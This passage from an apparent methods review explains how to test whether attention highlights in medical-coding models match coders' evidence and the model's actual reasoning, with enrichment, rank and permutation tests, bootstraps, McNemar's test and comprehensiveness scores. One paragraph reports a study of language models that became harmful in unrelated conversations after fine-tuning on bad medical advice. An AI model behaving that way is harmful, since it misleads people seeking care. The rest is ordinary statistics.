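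The result depends on which tokens count as the background. Edin and colleagues found that special tokens, such as punctuation and line breaks, make up 32.2% of the MDACE test notes but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. A model could therefore reach 1.4-fold enrichment by never highlighting special tokens. Without them, the example note would shrink to about 1,017 tokens and the evidence to about 28. If all 20 highlighted tokens are words, the enrichment falls from tenfold to about sevenfold and the p-value rises to 0.0016.

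### Using the whole ranking

The enrichment test does not use the model's ranking of the other 1,480 tokens. The rank-sum test, or Mann-Whitney test, uses the rank of every token. Its null hypothesis is that attention weights have the same distribution for evidence tokens as for other tokens, so the evidence tokens would be scattered randomly through the ranking. *WEADE*, a workflow for analysing gene data, applies Fisher's exact test (another name for the enrichment test) to gene lists with a cut-off, and the rank-sum test when every gene has a measurement.

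To calculate the statistic, pair each of the 30 evidence tokens with each of the 1,470 others and count the pairs in which the evidence token has more attention. Dividing that count by the 44,100 pairs gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of evidence found against the share of other tokens wrongly included as the highlight grows. The area under it equals the probability that a random evidence token outranks a random other token. Under the null hypothesis it averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

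$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1}{12\,K(N-K)}}=0.053,$$

so the AUC has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant.

The example note may well fail this test. If the 26 evidence tokens outside the top 20 are scattered at random, the AUC is about 0.56 and the p-value is 0.25. Conversely, if the 30 evidence tokens occupy places 21 to 50 in the ranking, the AUC is 0.99 even though the highlight contains no evidence. The AUC describes the model's weights as a whole, but a coder sees only the highlight, so enrichment or precision (the share of highlighted tokens that are evidence) is more relevant to a display.

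### Why significance is a poor measure of strength

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings of the same tokens, such as attention weights and gradient scores. For every pair of tokens, the two rankings either agree or disagree about which comes first. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. The null hypothesis is that the rankings are unrelated. For $n$ tokens without ties, tau then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

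$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}.$$

Jain and Wallace's datasets include movie-review sentences averaging 19 tokens and discharge summaries of patients with anemia averaging 2,188. At 19 tokens, tau must exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant, which means the rankings agree on two thirds of all pairs. At 2,188 tokens, a tau of 0.03 is enough, which means they agree on only 51.5% of pairs. A relationship too weak to be useful to a reader would therefore still be statistically significant in almost every discharge summary.

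In Jain and Wallace's results, tau between attention and gradients averages about 0.4 for both the sentences and the anemia notes, but it is significant for fewer than 60% of the sentences and for all of the notes. They attribute the difference to document length. If a paper reports only the share of notes with a significant correlation, that figure mostly reflects how long the notes are.

### Tokens in a phrase are not independent

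The formulas so far treat tokens as independent draws, but neighbouring tokens are correlated for several reasons. CAML computes each vector from ten adjacent words, so neighbouring positions share nine of their ten words and tend to get similar attention. A transformer may split "ciprofloxacin" into several tokens. Coders mark phrases, so a token next to evidence is likely to be evidence too. If a model attends to "urinary tract infection" and the coder marked that phrase, the count of matching tokens rises by three, although only one concept matched.

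Suppose the 20 attended tokens in the example form five runs of four. A more realistic null hypothesis keeps each run intact and places it at random in the note. A run of four fits inside a five-token span in two ways, so 12 of the 1,500 starting positions produce four hits (treating the note as a loop, so that every position is possible). The chance that at least one of the five runs lands on such a position is $1-(1-12/1500)^5=0.039$. Including cases where partial overlaps add up to at least four hits raises the probability of four or more hits to 0.043.

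The average number of hits expected by chance is still 0.4, so the enrichment is still tenfold. When placed at random, the five runs miss the evidence completely 85% of the time, compared with 67% for separate tokens, but a single run that overlaps the evidence can produce four hits. The variance of the count triples, and the p-value becomes about 85 times as large.

Geneticists face the same problem with stretches of DNA. The *regioneR* software (Gel, Díez-Villanueva and colleagues, 2015) tests whether two sets of genomic regions overlap more than expected by chance. It moves whole regions at random, and one option rotates them all together around the chromosome so that the distances between them stay the same. Gel and colleagues' rule that a good randomization should break the association being tested but preserve the internal structure also applies to text.

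### Permutation tests and how to shift text

The run-shifting test is a permutation test, which uses repeated rearrangements of the data instead of a formula for the distribution of chance scores. The analyst scores the real data, then repeatedly rearranges it in a way that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true, scoring each rearrangement. If $r$ of $R$ random rearrangements score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is $(r+1)/(R+1)$, the formula that *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses. Adding one to both counts includes the real arrangement, so the p-value can never be zero.

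A permutation test accounts for dependence between tokens only if the shuffling preserves that dependence. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests whether an attention head gives unusual weight to a prefix in the prompt by shuffling the head's weights across positions. The test sensibly excludes the first token, which attracts attention regardless of its content, and any attention from a token to itself. But it treats all the remaining positions as interchangeable. In a clinical note, that would make the p-value too small, as with the enrichment formula.

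Shifting the entire pattern of highlights along the note avoids this but has drawbacks. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026), a paper on time series, tries every possible shift and notes that the smallest possible p-value is one divided by the length of the series. For the example note, that is 1/1,500, or about 0.0007. Small shifts are also a problem because they leave the pattern partly aligned with the evidence. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which compares brain recordings with speech, finds that short recordings offer too few independent shifts for the method to be practical.

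Shift tests also need one of the two sequences to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same throughout. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) proves that under this condition a conservative version of the test never exceeds its stated false positive rate, although it has half the power of an approximate version. Discharge summaries aren't stationary. Inpatient evidence in MDACE is mostly near the beginning and end of the note, so a model that always highlights words from the final diagnosis list would match the evidence better than most shifted copies of its highlights, which fall in the middle, even if it didn't distinguish one diagnosis from another.

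One remedy is to move runs only within their own section of the note. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) similarly shuffles the labels of attention heads only within each layer of the network, where heads share inputs. As another check, Gel and colleagues move the regions a short distance from their true position and plot how quickly the association disappears. In a clinical note, the highlights match the evidence itself if a shift of ten tokens destroys the overlap, but only the area around it if the overlap hardly changes.

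### Patients as the unit of analysis

A valid p-value for one note does not show that the model would do as well on the next patient. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* raises this issue in genetics with the question, "What is the sampling unit?" An analyst can draw random genes or shuffle the labels of the people the genes came from, and these procedures test different null hypotheses. Likewise, randomizing tokens tests a different null hypothesis from randomizing patients.

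Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, measured how often a standard enrichment test produces false findings when it wrongly treats genes as independent. They shuffled the sample labels in 202 real gene-expression datasets, so that any finding had to be false. No more than 5% of the shuffles should have produced at least one false finding, but the rate often exceeded 50% and sometimes 80%. Resampling whole samples, which keeps the correlations between genes, brought the rate back under control.

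For highlights, the equivalent is a bootstrap over patients. The analyst draws patients at random with replacement to form a new sample of the original size, recalculates the average enrichment, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. If the interval excludes one, the data are hard to reconcile with the null hypothesis that highlights contain no more evidence than random text. Each draw includes all of a patient's notes, because some patients in MIMIC-III have several discharge summaries that repeat the same history.

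If the example had ten patients, each with one note of the same size, the highlight might have four hits in each of three notes and none in the other seven. That is 12 hits, compared with four expected by chance, a threefold enrichment. Pooling the tokens gives a p-value below 0.001. But resampling the patients gives an interval for the enrichment from 0 to 6, because the result depends on how often the three patients with hits are drawn. With only ten patients, the interval itself is rough. Adding patients would make the estimate more precise, whereas highlighting more tokens per note would not help much.

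The unit can also be the patient when a study examines the attention weights. *End-to-End Multimodal Multiple Instance Learning for Cancer Histopathology Classification with Dual-Attention Fusion* uses the rank-sum test to compare the attention a cancer model gives to each set of genes in two groups of patients. The differences largely disappear when the paper shuffles the patients' labels. This shows that attention varies with the disease label, but not that it falls on the right biological evidence.

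### Comparing two methods on the same cases

When two methods highlight the same notes, some notes are easy for both methods and others are hard. A paired test removes this shared variation by analyzing the difference between the methods on each note. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* found that, in language-processing experiments, tests that ignore the pairing often understate significance.

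The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the usual choice for scores such as F1 or enrichment per patient. It ranks the differences between paired scores by size and compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero (*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, 2017). A tiny p-value does not guarantee a large effect. *SAGE* (2026), a study of tumour images, tests whether weighting image patches by attention strengthens the correlation between visual concepts and predicted prognosis. Across 175 combinations of concept and patient group, the average increase is 0.07, with $p=4\times10^{-13}$. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because many of the combinations come from the same patients.

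For yes-or-no ratings there is McNemar's test. It drops the cases on which both methods succeeded or both failed. If $b$ is the number of cases where only the first method succeeded and $c$ the number where only the second did, then

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the methods have the same success rate, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. A $z$ above 1.96 or below $-1.96$ is significant.

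Mullenbach and colleagues gave no significance test for their physician's ratings of 100 codes. The physician rated 46 of CAML's attention highlights and 48 of the text search's as "informative". Treating these as two separate samples gives a p-value of 0.78, and no possible pairing of the ratings would make the difference significant. The "highly informative" counts are stronger evidence for attention, with 22 for attention and 13 for the ordinary convolutional network. Treating these as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.09.

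McNemar's test is the right one because the physician rated both methods' snippets for the same codes. The test requires the number of codes that had a top rating for both methods, which the paper does not report. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 13.

| Codes with a top rating for both | Only attention | Only CNN | $z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 13 | 1.52 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14 | 5 | 2.06 | 0.04 |
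| 13 | 9 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.003 |

Either end of the table is plausible, because shared top ratings could be common or rare. Different methods sometimes chose the same phrase, which would produce shared ratings, but the physician was supposed to reserve "highly informative" for snippets that stood out from the others, which would make shared top ratings rare. The comparison is also one of several that a reader could pick from the results, and it has the largest gap in its column. If the true rates were 22% and 13%, a study with separate samples would need roughly 275 codes per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

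With counts this small, the version of the test also matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. The traditional exact test was so conservative that it missed real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it was almost as powerful as the formula above.

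### Random seeds

The tests so far apply to a single trained model, but retraining the same design from another seed changes its attention weights. Edin and colleagues trained the standard model with ten seeds. On MDACE, attention had an average token F1 of 36.6 (standard deviation 5.3), and input times gradient had 31.6 (standard deviation 1.2). If the two scores vary independently and are normally distributed, input times gradient would score higher on about 18% of seeds, so a study with one seed could have reported the opposite ranking.

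With ten seeds, the average difference of five points is about three times its standard error, which is reasonably convincing evidence that the gap is not due to variation between seeds. But all ten models were tested on the same 61 notes, so adding seeds cannot show whether the gap would hold for other patients. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a study of repeated training runs of the language model BERT, proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples seeds and test cases together so that the confidence interval reflects variation in both.

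Counting the ten runs as ten times as many notes would repeat the mistake of treating tokens as independent. Such a mistake can greatly change a p-value. *TokEval* (2026) relates properties of tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, to the performance of language models in many languages. One association had an adjusted p-value of 0.00026 when the analysis treated results for the same tokenizer as independent and 0.063 when it did not.

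Some of the variation between seeds may also be harmless. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of attention between neighbouring tokens was unstable for 14.5% of pairs across variants of a small language model. In "extremely poor", each word got more attention than the other in about half of the variants. The paper tested only ten sentences and calls this evidence preliminary. But if two seeds highlight different words in "urinary infection", a token-level score counts a disagreement that a coder would hardly notice. Scoring whole phrases would remove this disagreement.

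### Testing many codes

When a model produces a separate heat map for each code, researchers can test which codes have good highlights. At a threshold of 0.05, testing 50 codes produces an average of 2.5 significant results by chance alone. Testing all 8,922 codes in Mullenbach and colleagues' dataset would produce about 446.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, $m$, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can reject more null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at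 most $0.05\,i/m$, and counts the $i$ smallest p-values as significant.

Suppose five codes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.039 and 0.30. One code is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm's and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. A developer who wants a list of codes worth a closer look can use Benjamini-Hochberg, but one who will tell coders that a particular code's highlights are reliable should use Holm's.

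None of these methods can correct p-values that were already wrong. In Gatti and colleagues' shuffled data, false positives persisted under Bonferroni and were more common under Benjamini-Hochberg. The same problem appears in the example note, where the naive p-value of 0.0005 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 codes (threshold 0.001), although the run-shifting p-value of 0.04 is not significant after a correction for two.

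Related codes also share notes and token vectors, so their results are not independent. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* scores its labels from the same activations, so their p-values are not independent either. It therefore reports the largest p-value for each task instead of combining them with Fisher's method, which assumes independence.

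Rare codes can be left out of the correction for multiple tests, since they could hardly reach significance, as long as the number of patients alone decides which codes stay in. *Time Series Data Mining for Linking the Shape of Bacterial Growth Curves* describes a riskier rule, which removed sparse gene categories that lacked significant enrichment. Removing tests because of their results makes the correction too lenient for the tests that remain.

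### An enrichment analysis of medical words

In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) ran a large enrichment analysis on medical text, although their scores are not attention weights. They studied language models that had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice and became harmful in unrelated conversations. They measured how much the fine-tuning had raised the model's probability of producing each of 409,330 tokens in the advice. The score therefore measures what the model learned from the text, not which words in a note lead to a diagnosis.

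In a Llama model, medical words made up 2.9% of the text but received only 0.44% of the attribution among the top 1% of tokens, which is 6.6 times less than their share of the text. Words that express certainty, such as "completely" and "safe", received 12.9% of that attribution but made up 5.3% of the text. Only 50 common terms counted as medical, so the exact figure for medical words depends on this narrow definition.

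Unexpected words tend to get larger scores, so a category could look enriched just because its words are hard to predict. To control for this, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five groups by how unlikely they were under the original model and recalculated the enrichment within each group. Medical words stayed under-represented in all five. Certainty words stayed over-represented in Llama, but most of their enrichment disappeared in a Qwen model that had shown the same overall pattern. The same control is worth using in a study of clinical highlights, to separate attention to evidence from attention to unusual words.

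### A protocol for testing highlights

1. Before calculating any overlap, fix the number of highlighted tokens, the treatment of punctuation and the minimum number of annotated patients for a code to enter the analysis.
2. Calculate enrichment among the top tokens and AUC for each patient, and report the averages ahead of any p-value. Repeat the enrichment within groups of equally common words.
3. For the chance baseline, move whole runs of highlighted tokens at random within their section of the note, at least 999 times. Then shift them all by about ten tokens to see whether the match is exact.
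4. Train several models from different seeds, ideally ten, and resample patients and seeds together to get a 95% interval.
5. Compare methods on the same patients and codes, with the Wilcoxon test for scores and the mid-p McNemar test for ratings. Publish how often both methods succeeded, only one did, or neither did, so that others can check the result.
6. Correct for the number of codes tested, and list the codes that failed along with those that passed.

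## Whether attention agrees with what moves the prediction

Researchers need access to the model, rather than clinicians' judgements, to test whether a highlight is faithful, because they have to find out which words change the model's output and whether the same words receive high attention.

They usually do this in one of two ways. They can score every word by some other measure of influence, such as gradients, and correlate those scores with attention. Or they can hide the highlighted words, or everything except those words, and record what happens to the prediction. (A third approach leaves the words alone and changes the attention weights themselves.)

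### Correlating attention with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace ran the correlation test on a range of language tasks, two of which used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. In one, the model predicts whether a summary carries the code for diabetes. In the other, every patient has anemia, and the model decides whether it is acute or chronic. For each test document, they took these steps:

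1. Run the model and store the attention weights and the prediction.
2. Calculate the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed.
3. Delete each word in turn, run the model again and record how far the output moves. This is occlusion, which they call leave-one-out.
4. Calculate Kendall's tau between attention and the gradient scores, and between attention and the leave-one-out scores.

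They compared several encoders. The recurrent encoder, a BiLSTM, processes the note word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also reflects the surrounding text. The averaging encoder gives each word a vector that depends on that word alone. Both have an attention layer on top.

| Task and class | Recurrent: gradients | Recurrent: leave-one-out | Averaging: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
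| Diabetes, code absent | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes, code present | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

A tau of 0.43 means that the two rankings put about 71% of word pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.81 means that they do so for about 90%.

The gap between the encoders follows from how the gradient works. In the notation used earlier, the model adds up $\alpha_n\beta^\top h_n$ over all positions $n$ before converting the total to a probability. With the attention weights fixed, the derivative of that total with respect to word $x_t$ is

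$$\sum_n \alpha_n\,\beta^\top\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial x_t}.$$

In the averaging model, word $t$ affects only its own vector, so its gradient has a single term, which contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor. Attention and gradients therefore correlate partly by construction. In the recurrent model, word $t$ affects the vectors at many positions, so its gradient depends on the attention weights at all of those positions. A low tau in this model suggests that information moved between positions before the attention step.

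Jain and Wallace doubt that insight into such a simple encoder is very useful. But they report that it classified documents about as well as the recurrent one (it was much worse at answering questions), so a developer who cares about explanations could reasonably choose it. A high tau would still not make the heat map trustworthy. In the toy note about a urinary infection, which uses this kind of encoder, attention shaded "infection" while the prediction depended on "ciprofloxacin".

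The toy note also shows that leave-one-out can make attention look more faithful than it is when the comparison ignores the direction of the change in output. Jain and Wallace measured only the size of the change. By that measure, "infection" is the most influential word, since deleting it moves the probability by 0.27, and tau between attention and leave-one-out is 0.67. But deleting "infection" raises the probability. If the words are ranked by how much deleting each one lowers the probability, "ciprofloxacin" comes first, "infection" comes last and tau is −0.67.

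### Five prediction tasks on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the gradient comparison on longer records, averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient. Three of its five tasks use MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient has. The other two are to predict complications in patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital.

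| Task | Recurrent encoder | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 |
| 25 conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover patients with and without the outcome. Predicting the 25 conditions is the task closest to medical coding. With the recurrent encoder, its correlation between attention and gradients is the lowest of all, tied with one of the hip surgery results, but with the averaging encoder it is the highest. So how far attention departs from the gradients seems to depend more on the encoder than on the task.

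Attention made the recurrent models much better at predicting, raising their AUC by roughly 0.10. But logistic regression on simple word counts came within 0.01 of the attention model's AUC on all five tasks, and its coefficients explain its predictions exactly, without a separate explanation method. A hospital that chose the attention model for these tasks would lose that exact explanation for almost no gain in AUC.

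### Whether gradients are a fair standard

This evidence counts against attention only if gradients and deletions are good measures of what the model used. Both can miss important words, as explained earlier.

Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection. They say they do not regard these measures as "ground truth", but argue that a poor correlation with several of them should still worry anyone who relies on attention. This argument works only if the other measures agree among themselves, because if every method disagrees with every other, attention's disagreement with them is not evidence of a problem specific to attention.

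Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked this. They compared attention with five attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two are different approximations of the same quantity, the SHAP value, which divides the prediction among the words according to what each adds to every possible combination of the others. They used a recurrent model with Jain and Wallace's design and DistilBERT, a small transformer, and explained 500 examples from each of five datasets. These are the average values of tau on their two film-review datasets:

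| Methods compared | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73–0.87 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50–0.65 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70–0.81 | 0.04–0.11 |
| Attention and each of the five | 0.11–0.25 | 0.05–0.25 |

With the recurrent model, the five methods largely agree with one another but not with attention, although they agree less on tasks that compare two sentences. Jain and Wallace's reply therefore holds for the kind of model they studied. It fails for the transformer, where even the two approximations of SHAP values are almost unrelated, and attention agrees with the other methods about as well as they agree with one another. Since PLM-ICD is a transformer, a low correlation between its attention and its gradients would not show which of the two was wrong.

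Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]* show the same problem in a transformer that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. Of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked as the strongest evidence for or against dementia, only 11 had the same direction under SHAP, about what chance would produce. The rank correlation was 0.36. Both methods gave high rankings to the same broad kinds of words, such as objects in the picture and fillers like "well", but differed in which words they ranked highest.

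Rank correlation also becomes less informative as the text gets longer, because tau counts every pair of words and most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter. Neely and colleagues show six heat maps for the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". The maps look alike at a glance, and all but one highlight "technically", yet the average tau between them is 0.01. In a 2,000-token note with 30 important tokens, 97% of the pairs contain no important token. A tau of 0.4 on such a note can occur whether two rankings agree perfectly or not at all about the 30 tokens that a coder would want to see.

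Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They suggest trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit human intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. Dropping rank correlation is sound advice, at least for transformers, because it is a flawed test of faithfulness. But replacing it with human judgment would test whether an explanation seems plausible to people rather than whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

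### Removing or keeping the highlighted words

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid the need for a second attribution method, because they compare the highlight with the model's own behaviour. Let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability of a code for note $X$, and let $R$ be the highlighted tokens. In the simplest version,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(X)-f(X\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(X)-f(R).$$

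These scores depend on how many tokens the highlight contains. Edin and colleagues therefore average over highlights of different sizes. They rank the tokens by attribution score, replace the top $i$ with mask tokens to get $X_{-i}$, and calculate

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\max\big(0,\;f(X)-f(X_{-i})\big)}{f(X)}.$$

For sufficiency, they mask everything except the top-ranked tokens and average in the same way. Dividing by $f(X)$ expresses each fall as a share of the original probability, and the maximum counts any rise as zero. They set $K$ to 100. When they included every token, comprehensiveness was close to one and sufficiency was close to zero for all methods, which made the methods hard to tell apart.

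This example computes the average for the toy note with $K=2$, using deletion instead of masking. The original probability is 0.56. Ranking words by attention puts "infection" first and "urinary" second. Ranking them by their contribution $\alpha\times\beta^\top h$ puts "ciprofloxacin" first and "infection" second.

| | Attention ranking | Contribution ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the top word | 0.83 | 0.37 |
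| Probability without the top two | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Probability with only the top word | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Probability with only the top two | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sufficiency | 0.33 | 0 |

Removing the top word in the contribution ranking lowers the probability by 34% of its original value, and removing the top two lowers it by 38%, for an average score of 0.36. The attention ranking scores zero because removing its top words only raises the probability.

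Real attention does much better than in this example. Edin and colleagues report these averages over ten seeds for a modified PLM-ICD, trained in the standard way and tested on the MDACE notes:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention rollout | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Attention | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.19 |
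| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Input times gradient | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Attention multiplied by input times gradient | 0.86 | 0.22 |

One way to interpret these scores is to assume that the probability drops to zero all at once. A comprehensiveness of 0.82 would then mean that the model stops predicting the code after losing about 18 of the top tokens. A sufficiency of 0.29 would mean that it predicts the code again once it has about 29 of them. For input times gradient, about 25 tokens would have to be removed to eliminate the prediction, but only 17 would be needed to restore it.

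Attention finds tokens that are necessary for the prediction slightly faster than the gradient methods do. It is worse at finding all the tokens the prediction depends on, and Edin and colleagues interpret this as attention giving important tokens low scores. Attention was also less stable across seeds, with a standard deviation in comprehensiveness of 0.08, compared with 0.01 for input times gradient.

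These results are hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that attention is not explanation. For this model, the attention ranking is far closer to the gradient methods than to random scores. This is consistent with the weak correlations because tau depends on the whole ranking, while these results depend on the top 100 tokens.

For DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers to trace the last layer's attention back to the input words. In the coding model, rollout was much less faithful than the final layer's weights alone. The low correlations Neely and colleagues found for attention in DistilBERT may therefore partly reflect rollout, although the disagreement among the other five methods does not depend on it.

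### When a note repeats its evidence

Li and colleagues applied the same idea to CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD but measured coding performance instead of probability. They checked how many of each model's most confident codes were correct (the top eight for the full code set, the top five for the 50 most frequent codes). They then repeated the check with only the most-attended tokens, and again with those tokens removed.

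With 200 highlighted tokens, or 11% to 16% of the text, PLM-ICD lost only 10% of its precision on the frequent codes and 25% on the full set, which suggests that the highlighted text was good evidence. But removing the most-attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt LAAT, and on the MIMIC-III data less than it hurt CAML, the oldest and simplest of the three. The highlighted text was nearly enough for PLM-ICD's predictions, but the model also predicted fairly well without it.

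Repeated evidence would produce this pattern. Suppose "hypertension" appears three times in a note with 1,000 other tokens. Each mention has an attention score of 9 and $\beta^\top h=4$, the other tokens have zero for both, and the offset $b$ is −2. The attention formula then gives these probabilities for the hypertension code:

| Text given to the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Whole note | 0.86 |
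| One mention removed | 0.85 |
| Two mentions removed | 0.83 |
| All three mentions removed | 0.12 |
| Only one mention kept | 0.88 |

A highlight on only one of the three mentions has an excellent sufficiency score (−0.02) but appears to fail on comprehensiveness (0.01), because when that mention is removed, most of the softmax weight goes to the other two. Only a highlight that covers all three has high comprehensiveness (0.74).

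Repetition is normal in discharge summaries. RD-IV-10 has about 2.4 marked spans for each code in a summary, and some of these spans are drugs. A highlight of 200 tokens should catch most repeated names, but it could miss a blood-pressure drug in the medication list. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that pre-training on medical text made PLM-ICD better at extracting information from whatever text remained. The two explanations are compatible, since a model can use the remaining drug name only if it has learned what the drug is for. RD-IV-10 could help test the repetition explanation. If repetition is the cause, removing the highlight should worsen predictions less for codes with many marked spans than for codes with one.

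Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words could support the code on their own, not whether the model relied on them in the full note. Suppose the model relied on the discharge diagnosis, but the highlight covered an equally clear mention in the patient's history. Keeping only the highlight would preserve the prediction, and removing it would change nothing. A faithful highlight on one of three mentions would produce the same pattern of scores, so good sufficiency with poor comprehensiveness is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

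The results also seem to conflict with the comprehensiveness of 0.82 that Edin and colleagues found for a close relative of PLM-ICD. The choice of outcome may explain much of the difference. If masking cuts a code's probability from 0.9 to 0.2, Edin and colleagues' formula gives a fall of 78%, but precision does not change if the code is still among the model's eight most confident. Precision can also count against a highlight that explains a mistake, so probability is the better outcome for judging faithfulness. If removing some words eliminates a wrong code, those words clearly influenced the model, but precision may go up.

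### Notes with holes in them

Both tests give the model text unlike its training data, since no real discharge summary contains 100 mask tokens or consists of 200 scattered fragments. If the probability drops, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the unusual input. Deleting words can also change the meaning of what remains. For example, removing "no evidence of" from "no evidence of pneumonia" leaves a diagnosis that the doctor had ruled out.

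Masking tokens at random offers a partial check, because it damages the note just as much without targeting the evidence. In Edin and colleagues' results, masking up to 100 random tokens lowered the probability by only 3% on average. Since masking alone did little harm, attention's comprehensiveness of 0.82 must come almost entirely from which tokens it selected.

There is no such reassurance for the sufficiency test, which masks nearly the whole note. When the tokens kept are random, the probability falls by 92%. This could be because the remaining text contains no evidence, because the model doesn't work properly on text with so much masked, or both. So a sufficiency of 0.29 may overstate how much evidence attention missed.

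One training method that Edin and colleagues tried fine-tunes the model on notes with about 90% of the input masked, so that masked notes are no longer unlike its training data. Sufficiency, where lower is better, improved from 0.29 to 0.24 for attention and from 0.17 to 0.15 for input times gradient. If the unfamiliarity of masked notes were the main problem, the improvement should have been larger. However, both changes are within one standard deviation across seeds, and they compare two different models, which these scores are not suited to.

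### Why the scores do not transfer between models

A score that averages the fall in probability as more tokens are removed is a perturbation-curve measure. Edin and colleagues point out that one such measure, the area over the perturbation curve, is unsuitable for comparing models. They therefore question two earlier studies that used it to conclude that robustly trained models have more faithful explanations.

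In the hypertension example, removing one highlighted mention from a note with three lowers the probability by 0.01. If the note had only one mention, removing it would lower the probability from 0.83 to 0.12, even though the highlight is equally faithful in both notes. Similarly, a model that uses every mention will score lower than a model that uses only the first, even if both highlights show exactly what each model used.

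The probability that remains when all the evidence is removed limits how large the relative fall can be. In the example it is 0.12, so no highlight could produce a relative fall of more than 86%. For a very common code, a model might still predict 0.4 from an empty note. If it originally predicted 0.8, even a perfect explanation could not produce a relative fall of more than 50%.

Edin and colleagues nevertheless compare scores across models themselves. They report that sufficiency, where higher is worse, was twice as high for attention in a model trained on the coders' marked evidence as for their own combination of model and method. But sufficiency was worse in that model for every established method they tested except rollout, rising from 0.17 to 0.26 for input times gradient and from 0.19 to 0.28 for integrated gradients. A rise across such different methods suggests that the model responds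 differently to masked notes, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to attention. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' comparison of CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. Comparing methods within one model, as in the table of Edin and colleagues' results above, is much safer because the model and its limits are the same for every method.

### Deletion and insertion in a dementia detector

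Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used a related pair of tests in August 2026, on integrated gradients rather than attention. Their deletion score is the fall in the predicted probability of dementia when the model loses the highest-ranked words. Their insertion score is the rise when those words return:

$$\Delta_{\text{del}}=P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{masked}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{ins}}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{masked start}}.$$

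Both should be positive if the words really support the prediction. (If the insertion test started from the same masked text and restored all the masked words, the two scores would be identical. The published scores differ, so the starting text presumably hides more.)

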